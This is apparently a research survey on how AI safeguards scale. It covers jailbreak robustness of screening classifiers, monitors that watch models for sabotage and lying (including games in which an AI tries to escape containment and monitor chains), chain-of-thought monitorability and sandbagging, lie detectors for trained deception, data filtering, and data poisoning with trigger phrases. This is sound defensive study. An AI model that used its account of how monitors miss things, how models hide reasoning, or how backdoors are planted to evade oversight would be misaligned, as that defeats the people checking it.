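A company that hosts its own model can screen each conversation with a separate classifier, so an attacker has to get past both the classifier and the model's training. Most of the evidence on these classifiers comes from tests of commercial systems, which report the hours experts needed to break a system or the attack success rates for successive releases, and almost never a fitted curve. Such data can show that one system is harder to break than another, but usually not how fast an attacker's success rises with effort.

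### Training a classifier from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at Anthropic for training classifiers from a constitution, a set of written rules about what the classifier should allow and block. For chemical weapons, the rules permit explanations of school chemistry and forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training then writes requests and answers for every category. The developers create more examples by paraphrasing these, translating them and combining them with known jailbreaks. They also have a model write new attacks, and add ordinary conversations so that the classifier doesn't learn to block too much. When a new threat appears, they can change the rules and generate new data.

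The 2025 system used two classifiers, both fine-tuned language models. The input classifier reads the request, and the output classifier estimates, after each token the model writes, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer.

A stricter threshold blocks more attacks but also more innocent users. Two classifiers are therefore comparable only if they wrongly block about the same share of harmless traffic.

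### Attack success, refusals and compute

Sharma and colleagues first tested a very strict prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all harmful requests in a domain. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten test questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons with even half the detail an unprotected model gives. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic.

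On a sample of prompts from this programme, a model with no safety training gave harmful answers 16% of the time. The rate fell to 14% with safety training alone, 2% with safety training and an input classifier, and 0.5% with safety training and both classifiers.

The team then trained smaller classifiers, with many more rules about harmless content, and tested them on kinds of automated attack left out of the training data. Attack success fell from 86% to below 5%, cutting the odds of success more than a hundredfold. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the system used 23.7% more compute. The gain is large, but the test covers only one level of attack effort.

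Sharma and colleagues varied the defender's resources and found that, at a fixed rate of false alarms, classifiers caught more attacks when they were larger, had more training data or trained on more varied examples. They did not fit exponents to these results or vary the attacks.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) greatly reduced the compute needed for screening. Their new classifier evaluates each answer together with the request. In the final version, a linear probe (a simple formula applied to the protected model's internal signals) checks all traffic with almost no extra compute. It passes the most suspicious 5.5% to a full classifier, and the system combines the two scores. Because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, they catch more together than either does alone.

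| System | Compute (2025 design = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities | Attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Request and answer judged together | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

An attack counts as a serious vulnerability here if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. If the 2025 design still added about 24% to the cost of running a model, the final version would add less than 1%.

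The gain in robustness is less certain than the saving in compute. At the 2025 design's rate of discovery, testers would find an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and they would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The rewards, half of the questions and the protected model also changed between tests. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version in 1,736 hours of testing. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers in sequence, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

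Classifiers can also make a successful attack less useful. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74% without an attack to 49% under one and 32% under another, both of the kind that had got past the 2025 design. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the best universal jailbreak the company found left GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities almost intact. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it.

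### Expert hours to a universal jailbreak

The most widely quoted figures on progress come from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. The institute tested whether two leading systems, released six months apart, would help with biological misuse. Its experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the earlier system and over 7 hours for the later one. The UK government described this as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations.

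Two tests are too few to estimate the error in a trend, because a straight line fits any two points exactly. If the time required kept growing by a factor of 40 every six months, a system released 18 months after the later one would withstand about 450,000 hours of expert work, or about 50 years of continuous work. The institute's later results don't fit this trend. In spring 2026, it needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for cyberattack requests to GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. It found such jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before release, some within hours, according to Penligent, a security vendor. OpenAI fixed the ones reported to it.

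These later tests concerned cyberattacks, so they don't show that protection against biological misuse has stalled. But the choice of domain can matter as much as the release date. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, put the time needed at 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, a thirtyfold gap at a single point in time.

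The hours also measure different things, because the experts applied a publicly known weakness in the 10-minute result, while the 7-hour result required a new attack. Once someone has found a universal jailbreak, others can reuse it with little effort until the developer fixes it. Discovery times also usually leave out the time spent by people who found nothing. The person who found the one serious vulnerability in Cunningham and colleagues' final system took 30 hours, but the testers spent 1,736 hours in total.

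The amount an expert can do in an hour also varies from test to test. OpenAI has given the UK AI Security Institute prototypes of its safeguards and access to its safety monitor's reasoning, and has switched off some protections so that testers could examine others separately. An outsider without this access would probably need longer. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated way of generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which should let experts do more in each hour.

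Running the same attacks on every model avoids some of these problems. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tried 1,000 randomly assembled attacks on each of several models and estimated the cost of finding one that worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one domain. The estimated cost was about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found no such attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that finding one for these models would cost at least about $14,000. The test excluded attacks that adapt to the model's replies.

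### One gain per release

Suppose each new release includes one fix that triples the time experts need to break the model's safeguards. If the first release takes 1 hour, the next four take 3, 9, 27 and 81 hours. If hours are plotted on a logarithmic scale against releases, the points form a straight line, although every fix changed only the constant. Releases are not a resource that anyone can scale, and the line will continue only if developers keep finding fixes of the same size. Within each release, extra effort helps the attacker as much as before.

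OpenAI's results on prompt injection look like such a line. On its test of search and function calls, the failure rate fell from 58% for GPT-5.1 to 43% for GPT-5.2, 30% for GPT-5.4 and 9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the test uses known attacks, so it mainly measures how well OpenAI has fixed weaknesses it already knew about.

Its tests on biology show no steady improvement. They cover the models' own training, without the screening system:

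| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers to the most severe requests | 10.0% | 3.9% | 4.2% | 5.7% |
| Wrongful refusals of harmless requests | 15.2% | 30.4% | 8.3% | 1.1% |

GPT-5.4 gave the fewest unsafe answers but also wrongly refused the most requests, so part of its apparent safety may just come from refusing more often. GPT-5.6 Sol gave slightly more unsafe answers than GPT-5.5 but wrongly refused far fewer requests.

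The next release, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests on a set of cyberattack jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits the gain to new training techniques. The UK AI Security Institute likewise attributes differences in robustness mostly to the effort developers put into defences. In its data, a model's score on a standard capability test explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

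### Three Claude models under similar attacks

An independent study of Anthropic's models also found that robustness can fall from one version to the next. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the newer Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful.

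Franco compared fixed ways of disguising a request with a single persuasive rewording and with an adaptive search, in which another model revises the request after seeing the target model's replies.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| Persuasive rewording | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Adaptive search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Rewording and search combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
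| Share of attempts that got any reply | 91% | 56% | 76% |
| Adaptive search, counting only attempts with a reply | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |

Fixed disguises almost never worked in nearly 47,000 attempts on each of the two models tested. This is consistent with the leaderboard results, which came only from non-adaptive attacks and included no universal jailbreak for Opus 4.8 or Fable 5. Adaptive attacks still worked on all three models.

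Much of Fable 5's advantage under adaptive search came from not replying. When it did reply, it was about as easy to break as Opus 4.8. Fable 5 also resisted persuasion better than Opus 4.8, and this wasn't just because it replied less often, since the gap remained among attempts that got a reply.

The changes also went in opposite directions. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the adaptive search's success rate fell from 10.2% to 5.5% on child safety but rose from 2.9% to 11.3% on crime and economic harm. A single shift in the constant would have moved both the same way. Timm and colleagues found a similar pattern in xAI's models. Expert-guided attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in every other domain they produced at least as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3.

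The size of Fable 5.1's setback is uncertain because Franco used a newer attacking model against it than against the other two. The ranking of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 also depends on how many judges' votes are required. If one vote in five were enough, Opus 4.8 would do slightly worse than Fable 5.1. Franco did not model the output filters and monitoring of a full product, so the rates measure the models more than the screens around them.

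### Measuring a classifier's effect on the slope

To find out whether a classifier changes the slope, researchers would have to attack the same model with and without it, at several levels of effort. The invented figures below show why testing at one level of effort isn't enough. Without a classifier, the odds of success rise as the square root of effort. All three classifiers cut the success rate from 9% to 1% at an effort of 100.

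| Attack effort | No classifier | Lower constant | Flatter slope | Limit at 11% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 9% | 3% | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | 91% | 50% | 9% | 10% |
| 100,000,000 | 99% | 91% | 24% | 11% |

The developer would have to leave the classifier unchanged during the test and report the share of harmless traffic it blocks. Otherwise a patch or a stricter threshold partway through could look like a flatter slope. OpenAI's best universal jailbreak, for example, succeeded on 10% of tasks with blocking enabled, and on none after the company added further protections. That fix is weak evidence of how much effort the next jailbreak will take.

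The share of attacks a classifier catches doesn't show whether it changes the slope or only the constant, either. On OpenAI's own difficult test set, the GPT-5.6 monitoring system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of cyber cases. If it missed cyber cases at random, an attacker would need about five times as many attempts, which is a change in the constant. If it always missed the same kinds of case, an attacker who found one of those kinds could keep using it.

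The GPT-5.6 system card includes a jailbreak test at several attacker budgets, and GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well on it as GPT-5.5. But the test leaves out the classifiers, and OpenAI expects the test results to vary more at high budgets.

The leaderboard allows a rough comparison between models at two levels of effort. Timm and colleagues followed the random search with 500 attacks assembled under expert guidance. The share of attacks that qualified as universal jailbreaks rose from 6.3% to 77% for Grok 4.5 and from 1.8% to 46% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The odds that an attack qualified were 3.7 times as high for Grok as for Gemini under random search and 3.9 times as high under expert guidance. The nearly equal ratios suggest that the two models differ mainly in the constant, although expert guidance is not a measured amount of effort. The same ratio can't be calculated for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6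 Sol, which have some of the strongest safeguards, because neither search found a universal jailbreak for either model.

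## Monitoring models with other models

A screening classifier checks for misuse by a model's users, whereas a monitor checks for misbehaviour by the model, such as cheating on a task, lying or sabotaging code. The monitored model becomes more capable with each release, so the relevant scaling variable is the capability gap between it and the monitor.

### A rating for each side

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat monitoring as a game. A player called the Guard tries to catch or contain another called Houdini. They had language models play against each other in both roles and gave each model two Elo ratings, the kind used in chess, one for each role. With ratings E_G for the Guard and E_H for Houdini, the Guard wins with probability

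p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of 10 to 1.

They then plotted these ratings against general capability, measured by each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on people's preferences between answers. They expected a sloping straight line with a flat stretch at each end, because a very weak model can't play the game and a very strong one already plays it perfectly. The slope and both flat stretches appeared in a simple counting game with a known winning strategy.

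Elo is a logarithmic scale of the odds of winning, so these straight lines correspond to power laws. If each tenfold increase in compute added 100 points of general capability, and each of those points added one point in the game, the odds of winning would rise as compute to the power 0.25.

### Fixed and improving monitors

On the straight stretch, a Guard with general capability g_G has a rating of b_G + m_G·g_G, and a Houdini with general capability g_H has a rating of b_H + m_H·g_H. The Guard's lead is

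E_G − E_H = (b_G − b_H) + m_G·g_G − m_H·g_H

If the monitor is fixed, only the watched model's score, g_H, grows. The monitor's lead shrinks steadily, and its odds of success fall tenfold each time g_H rises by 400/m_H points.

If developers upgrade the monitor along with the watched model, keeping it d points behind, the lead becomes

(b_G − b_H − m_G·d) + (m_G − m_H)·g_H

The gap d now affects only the constant. Whether monitoring gets easier or harder over time depends on which side has the steeper slope.

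The invented figures below show the monitor's success rate when both sides start level and m_H is 1. In the last three columns, the monitor gains as much general capability as the watched model.

| Points gained by the watched model | Fixed monitor | Improving, m_G = 0.5 | Improving, m_G = 1 | Improving, m_G = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 24% | 36% | 50% | 64% |
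| 400 | 9% | 24% | 50% | 76% |
| 800 | 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |

A better prompt that adds 100 points to the monitor's rating multiplies its odds of success by 1.8 in every cell. This gain is constant, and it disappears once the watched model gains another 100 points if the monitor doesn't improve further.

### Slopes in four games

Engels and colleagues measured the slopes in four games meant to resemble real oversight:

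| Game | The Guard's task | Steeper slope |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them | Guard |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | Guard |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer looks for a hidden flaw in a program | Houdini |
| Wargames | Contain an AI system that tries to break out in a simulated near future | Guard |

In three of the four games, then, a monitor that improves along with the model it monitors should win more often as both improve. In Debate, more capable models were hardly any better at misleading the judge, so even a judge that doesn't improve should perform only slightly worse as debaters get better.

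Backdoor Code, the exception, is less worrying than its steep slope makes it look. Houdini had to write a flaw that worked and escaped notice. More capable models wrote working flaws more often, but the reviewers caught those flaws just as easily. The slope therefore reflects programming skill more than deception, and it would probably level off once models could nearly always write a working flaw.

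Engels and colleagues estimated the chance of successfully overseeing a model 400 points more capable than the first monitor. It ranged from 9.4% in Wargames to 51.7% in Debate, where a judge who guesses is right half the time. These figures assume the best possible chain of intermediate monitors. They are extrapolations, since the models in the experiments spanned only 274 points, from 1,103 to 1,377. The experiments prompted the models to deceive, and a model that had learned to deceive in training might have a different slope.

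METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) also found that the capability gap matters for software agents, which completed more side tasks unnoticed when they were more capable relative to the monitor.

A monitor can help even when it is less capable than the agent it monitors. In *Interactive Monitoring* (2026), agents completed fewer hidden side tasks when a monitor questioned them about their behaviour than when they only expected oversight. The reduction was 13.3 percentage points when the monitor was less capable than the agent (95% interval 3.9 to 23.9) and 27.2 points when it was more capable (11.1 to 43.9). The intervals overlap widely, and the three monitors asked different questions at different rates, so we can't attribute the difference between these reductions to the capability gap between monitor and agent.

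### Chaining monitors

If one monitor is too weak to oversee the target model, developers could build a chain of monitors. The first oversees a slightly stronger model. If that model passes, it oversees an even stronger one, and so on up to the target. Every step has to succeed, so the chain's overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

When both slopes are 1, the formula of Engels and colleagues for n equal steps is

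p(n) = [1 + 10^((Δ/n − h)/400)]^(−n)

Here Δ is the gap in general capability between the first monitor and the target, and h is the head start, the Guard's lead in the game when both players are equally capable. The paper writes h as the difference between two other quantities. Each added step makes every step easier but adds another chance to fail.

For a target 500 points above the first monitor, the formula gives these chances of success:

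| Steps | No head start | 200-point head start | 400-point head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 15% | 36% |
| 2 | 4% | 18% | 49% |
| 3 | 2% | 16% | 50% |
| 4 | 1% | 14% | 47% |

In the middle column, a single monitor is 300 points behind in the game and succeeds 15% of the time. With two steps, each monitor is 50 points behind and succeeds 43% of the time, so the chance that both succeed is 18%. A third step raises the chance per step to 55%, but the chance that all three succeed is only 16%.

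Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best when there is no head start. In games that strongly favour the Guard, the best number of steps approaches Δ·ln(10)/400, or one step for every 174 points of the gap Δ. For a gap of 1,500 points, this formula gives 8.63, and they found by numerical search that nine steps was best.

Chaining can change the slope as well as the constant. With a single monitor, the head start only shifts the constant, and once the gap is large, each further 400 points cuts the chance of success tenfold. With the best chain, each further 400 points cuts it by a factor of about 3.9 if the head start is 200 points and about 1.7 if it is 400. The chance still falls towards zero as the gap widens, because no step in this model is certain to succeed.

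If the Guard's slope is steeper than Houdini's, the Guard's advantage grows along the chain and longer chains help, as they did in the estimates for Mafia, Debate and Wargames. In Backdoor Code, the Guard's advantage shrinks as both sides improve, so chaining helped only over a limited range.

The multiplication is also valid only if the result of one step doesn't affect the next. The experiments covered only single steps, but one undetected failure could corrupt every later monitor in the chain. Developers would also have to repeat the process for each new generation of models. If the whole chain fails 10% of the time, the chance of no failures drops below half after seven repetitions.

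### Reading the watched model's reasoning

The rules are constant in the games, but developers can also change what the monitor sees. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 tests, in 24 environments, that measure how well a monitor can use a model's written reasoning to work out what the model did and why. Some tests cover misbehaviour, such as cheating, and others cover harmless facts, such as which theorem the model used. The score is the share of cases with the property being tested for that the monitor detects, multiplied by the share of cases without it that the monitor correctly clears, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero.

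In almost every test, monitors did much better when they read the model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions and answers. Their scores also rose with the length of the reasoning. However, they did very poorly on a test of whether a model's reasoning reveals that it is flattering the user.

OpenAI trained models of different sizes, spanning a hundredfold range of pretraining compute, and gave them all the same kind of reinforcement learning. A small model that reasoned for longer could come close to the abilities of a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor, probably because a larger model can do more of its thinking without writing it down. OpenAI calls the extra compute the small model needs a monitorability tax. It trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one was well off the trend, so the results show the direction of the effect but are not enough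 to estimate a scaling exponent. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, larger models are also somewhat better at controlling what they write in their reasoning, though this control weakens with longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning.

In two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability scores rose in the early steps and then changed little. Reinforcement learning might be expected to make reasoning less readable, since it rewards correct answers and not clear explanations. Scores on a test of sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, seemed to decline late in training, but *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traced the decline to noise.

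In tests of this type, researchers change something in the prompt and check whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the model's behaviour. The researchers sampled 30 answers with the change and 30 without it for each problem, and kept the problems where the behaviour was more common with the change. But even if the change has no effect, random variation will make the behaviour look more common on about half of the problems. Late in training the model had almost stopped sandbagging, so on most of the problems they kept, there was no effect for the monitor to detect.

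Guan and colleagues now use 60% of the samples to decide which problems to keep and the rest to measure detection. From about step 600 onwards, too few problems pass this filter to give a reliable score. The correction removes the apparent decline in detection but leaves no evidence of what happened to it at that stage. The same difficulty will affect any attempt to measure a monitor's slope on models that rarely misbehave.

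Using more compute for the monitor, through a larger model or longer reasoning, also improved detection. When OpenAI monitored o4-mini, extra reasoning by the monitor raised the score faster if the monitor could read o4-mini's reasoning than if it saw only the actions and answers. Access to the reasoning therefore made the curve of score against monitor compute steeper, rather than only raising it by a fixed amount, though OpenAI reports no fitted exponents.

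Asking the watched model a follow-up question, such as whether it had done anything "sketchy", also raised the scores. The gain was largest when the model had originally reasoned little, so it varied with the amount of original reasoning. Most of the useful information came from the reasoning before the model's reply, and the monitor improved less when it saw only the reply.

### Training under a lie detector

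A monitor can also influence training. If the labellers who compare pairs of answers for a reward model fall for plausible lies, the main model learns to lie. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) tested a remedy in which a lie detector sends suspicious answers to a more careful and expensive labeller.

Their detector is a linear probe on the model's internal signals, like the one in Anthropic's screening system. They set its threshold to catch a chosen share of lies, from 60% to 99%. Both labellers were simulated, and they preferred an unflagged lie to the truth 73% of the time and a flagged lie 12% of the time. After training, they counted a reply as undetected deception if GPT-4o judged it deceptive and the detector, at a very strict setting, did not flag it. They also set the same limit on how far reinforcement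 learning could change each model, regardless of size.

At a detection rate of 99%, undetected deception fell from 34% of replies for the 1-billion-parameter Llama-3 model to 14% for the 405-billion-parameter model. A power law through these two points has an exponent of about 0.15, so ten times the parameters would cut undetected deception by about 29%. The exponent is rough because it uses only the smallest and largest models, and the team ran few experiments on the largest.

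The trend was robust only at detection rates of 80% or more. At lower rates, the evidence for a decline in the Llama models was weak and depended on a single run of the largest model. In six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, undetected deception fell clearly with size at detection rates of 90% and 99% but showed no significant trend at 70% or below.

This suggests that raising the detection rate changes the slope against model size. But the study doesn't directly test whether the slopes differ, and a trend can be significant at one detection rate and not another even if the true slopes are the same.

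Two opposing effects may explain the pattern. Larger models lied less even before reinforcement learning, which lowers undetected deception. But when the detector caught 80% of lies or fewer, larger reward models also learned more of the cheap labeller's preference for undetected lies, which raises it. At higher detection rates, few undetected lies remain in the training data, and this second effect showed no significant trend with size. Part of the fall from 34% to 14% therefore comes from the models, not the detector.

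The probe is a monitor that improves, because developers train a new one on the signals of each model they watch. If the share of lies caught is held fixed, a better probe raises fewer false alarms. When set to catch 90% of lies, the probe wrongly flagged less than 3% of truthful answers for all models above 1 billion parameters.

That low rate depended on training the detector on the same kind of data as the model. The detector did worse when it was trained on answers written by other models or people, while an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on answers in its own style. At high detection rates, it then flagged more than half of the truthful answers. With a detector trained on a different dataset, the false alarm rate on Qwen3 models exceeded 30% at a detection rate of 90%. Developers could still keep undetected deception low, but the expensive labeller would have to check far more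 honest answers.

### Prompted lies and trained lies

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested whether lie detectors keep up with more capable models. It used prompts to make 31 open models, from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, lie about facts they knew. Four detectors all worked better on the more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

Three of the detectors were retrained for each model, so they could improve along with it. The fourth, GPT-5.5 Pro, was a fixed monitor that read the model's reasoning and answer. Its results also improved as the models it watched became more capable, whereas the Elo formula predicts that a fixed monitor will do worse. More capable models may have made their lies easier to recognise in their reasoning, since nobody had told them to hide anything there. GPT-5.5 Pro was also probably more capable than the models it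 watched, so the test provides little evidence about what happens when a model is more capable than its monitor.

The detectors did much worse on models trained to lie than on models prompted to lie. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to act on a hidden belief or aim and deny it when asked. One was trained to translate sentences as if the user were a woman, but to claim not to know the user's gender. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Guessing would score 0.50.

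| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the signals behind the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

GPT-5.5 Pro scored 0.82 on the trained lies, but the test favoured it because the team kept only cases where the model's reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

All 13 models were versions of two closely related Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. The rising trend across the 31 models therefore applies only to prompted lies, and no one has yet measured a slope for lies that a model learned in training.

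## Filtering training data and the effect of scale

Monitors, screening classifiers and refusal training are all safeguards for a model that may already have dangerous knowledge. Developers can instead keep that knowledge out by removing the relevant text before training. Filtering also helps with open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run without a classifier or monitor.

Filtering is probably the strongest candidate for a safety method that changes a slope. The main evidence comes from *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), which used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to keep models from learning it without damaging their knowledge of related subjects such as biology.

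### Documents and tokens

A document filter discards a whole page if a classifier judges it to be medical, while a token filter acts only on the medical words and phrases within a page. Rathi and Radford tried two kinds of token filter. Masking lets the model read the medical tokens but doesn't train it to predict them. Removal also replaces the tokens with a placeholder, so the model never sees them.

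Medical text was widely scattered, and only about 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens. The document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. A document filter therefore misses many short medical passages and removes a lot of harmless text. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering damaged knowledge of biology less than document filtering did.

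Discarding good text along with dangerous text may matter more as compute grows faster than the supply of text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) studied filters that select for quality, not safety, and found that with enough compute, training on unfiltered data worked best. If large models can learn something even from poor text, a safety filter that removes good text deprives them of useful training data.

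### Converting a loss into a slowdown

Rathi and Radford trained models of six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They increased the amount of training text in proportion to model size, so compute varied almost 900-fold. They measured each model's loss (its prediction error) on medical articles and estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. The compute slowdown is the filtered model's compute divided by this estimate.

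For the largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal. Compute grows with the square of model size here, so these slowdowns mean that the model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters after document filtering, and one with 22 million after token removal.

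The slowdown grew with model size under both kinds of filter. If filtering changed only the constant, the slowdown would be the same at every size, like the compute multiplier between two training methods that differ only in their constants. If filtering lowers the slope from a to a_f, the slowdown grows as compute to the power 1 − a_f/a.

The table shows the size of the unfiltered model that would match each filtered model in two cases, one where the slowdown is 7,000 at every size and one where it rises from 100 at the smallest size to 7,000. The 100 is invented, because Rathi and Radford plot the rise but don't list the values for smaller models.

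| Filtered model | Match if slowdown is fixed | Match if slowdown grows |
|---|---|---|
| 61 million | 0.7 million | 6 million |
| 521 million | 6 million | 14 million |
| 1.8 billion | 22 million | 22 million |

In the middle column, when the filtered model grows 30-fold, the unfiltered model that matches it also grows 30-fold, so filtering has changed only the constant. In the last column, the matching unfiltered model grows less than fourfold. The filtered slope would then be a little over a third of the unfiltered one. Rathi and Radford's fitted curves change in the same direction as this example, with a smaller exponent on medical text after filtering.

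### How secure the change of slope is

The figure of 7,000 is less certain than the trend. It seems to depend on extending the unfiltered line below the smallest model in the series, to one with 22 million parameters. The 30-fold slowdown for document filtering doesn't require this extrapolation.

The slope also describes prediction error, not medical ability. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that loss overstates the effect of masking, because masking directly stops the model from learning to predict medical words. They therefore gave the largest models medical exams. The filtered models scored close to chance on two of them, with no noticeable decline in unrelated subjects. One token-filtered model attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media. Nobody has measured a slope for medical ability itself, because smaller models did too badly on these exams even without filtering.

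A higher limit could produce the same pattern as a flatter slope. If the filtered models stopped improving at medicine, the slowdown would grow in proportion to compute. Six model sizes are too few to tell the two apart with much confidence, but either would favour the defender.

Either way, the result is a little surprising, because one would expect a leaky filter to change only the constant. A filter that misses 1% of medical text lets through 30 times as much of it when the training set is 30 times as large. Under an ordinary power law for data, removing a fixed share of the text multiplies the error by a fixed factor. One possible explanation is that the missed text teaches less medicine than the text the filter catches, perhaps because the missed text mentions the subject only in passing.

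### What fine-tuning can restore

Someone who has a model's weights can try to restore the knowledge that filtering removed. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* on models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 550 billion tokens. They filtered out documents containing terms associated with biological threats, using relatively harmless knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Their stricter filter removed 8 to 9% of documents. Another version, which used a second classifier to keep harmless documents, took less than 1% of training compute. They observed no decline in unrelated abilities with either filter.

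The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid circuit breaking, the defence that disrupts a model's internal signals, but restored nothing in the filtered models.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that this is still a modest amount of fine-tuning. It took about 17 hours on two processors and used less than 0.06% as many tokens as training. Good data may be harder for an attacker to get than compute. The research dataset used in these attacks, together with its related tests, cost more than $200,000 to produce.

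All these models were the same size, so the experiment can't measure a slope. Rathi and Radford compared models of different sizes, with mixed results. For the 1.8-billion-parameter model, restoring medical performance to the unfiltered level took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after RMU, a leading method for making a trained model unlearn a subject. After document filtering, it took only 1.5 times as many as after RMU. The advantage over unlearning grew with model size.

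Filtering made medicine disproportionately slower to learn in pretraining, but the fine-tuning compute needed to undo each method fell as a share of pretraining compute as models grew. The absolute amount can still rise if this share falls more slowly than pretraining compute grows.

The more recent *DETER* (2026) found much weaker protection. A filtered model with about a billion parameters matched the unfiltered model's loss on medical articles after only 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning. Also training against medical text during pretraining, which the paper calls suppression, raised the number of tokens needed to 2.09 million. This is about twenty times as many, but still only 0.01% of the tokens used in pretraining.

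The contrast with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* is probably largely due to the studies measuring different things. A model may reduce its average error on medical articles by picking up their style and vocabulary, whereas *Deep Ignorance* tested knowledge of particular facts. The models also differed in size, training and subject, so the two figures can't show a trend.

A more basic weakness of filtering is that the prompt can supply the missing information. When given a passage containing the answer, the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues did well on questions they could not otherwise answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences held when the models were fine-tuned and then given the passage with the question. A model with a search tool could look up what its training left out, so a slowdown in pretraining that grows with scale doesn't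 imply that protection in use also grows.

### A fixed number of poisoned documents

The medical experiments suggest that a leaky filter can become more effective with scale, but research on data poisoning gives a reason for caution. In data poisoning, an attacker plants documents in the training data to teach a model a hidden behaviour. If the model needed a fixed percentage of poisoned text to learn the behaviour, larger training sets would dilute the attack.

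Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that larger training sets did not dilute the effect of poisoned documents. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The poisoned documents were meant to teach a harmless behaviour, producing gibberish after a trigger phrase. Models of every size learned it from 250 poisoned documents, but none did from 100.

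250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest models at their standard amount of data, and 0.00016% for the largest. The number of documents the attack needs therefore has a slope of about zero against training set size, which is the worst case for a defender who relies on dilution.

The experiment doesn't determine this slope exactly. The true threshold lay between 100 and 250 documents at each size, so it could have risen by a factor of up to 2.5 while clean data grew more than 20-fold. Those figures alone would allow an exponent as high as 0.3, but 250 documents had a similar effect at all sizes, which suggests a value closer to zero.

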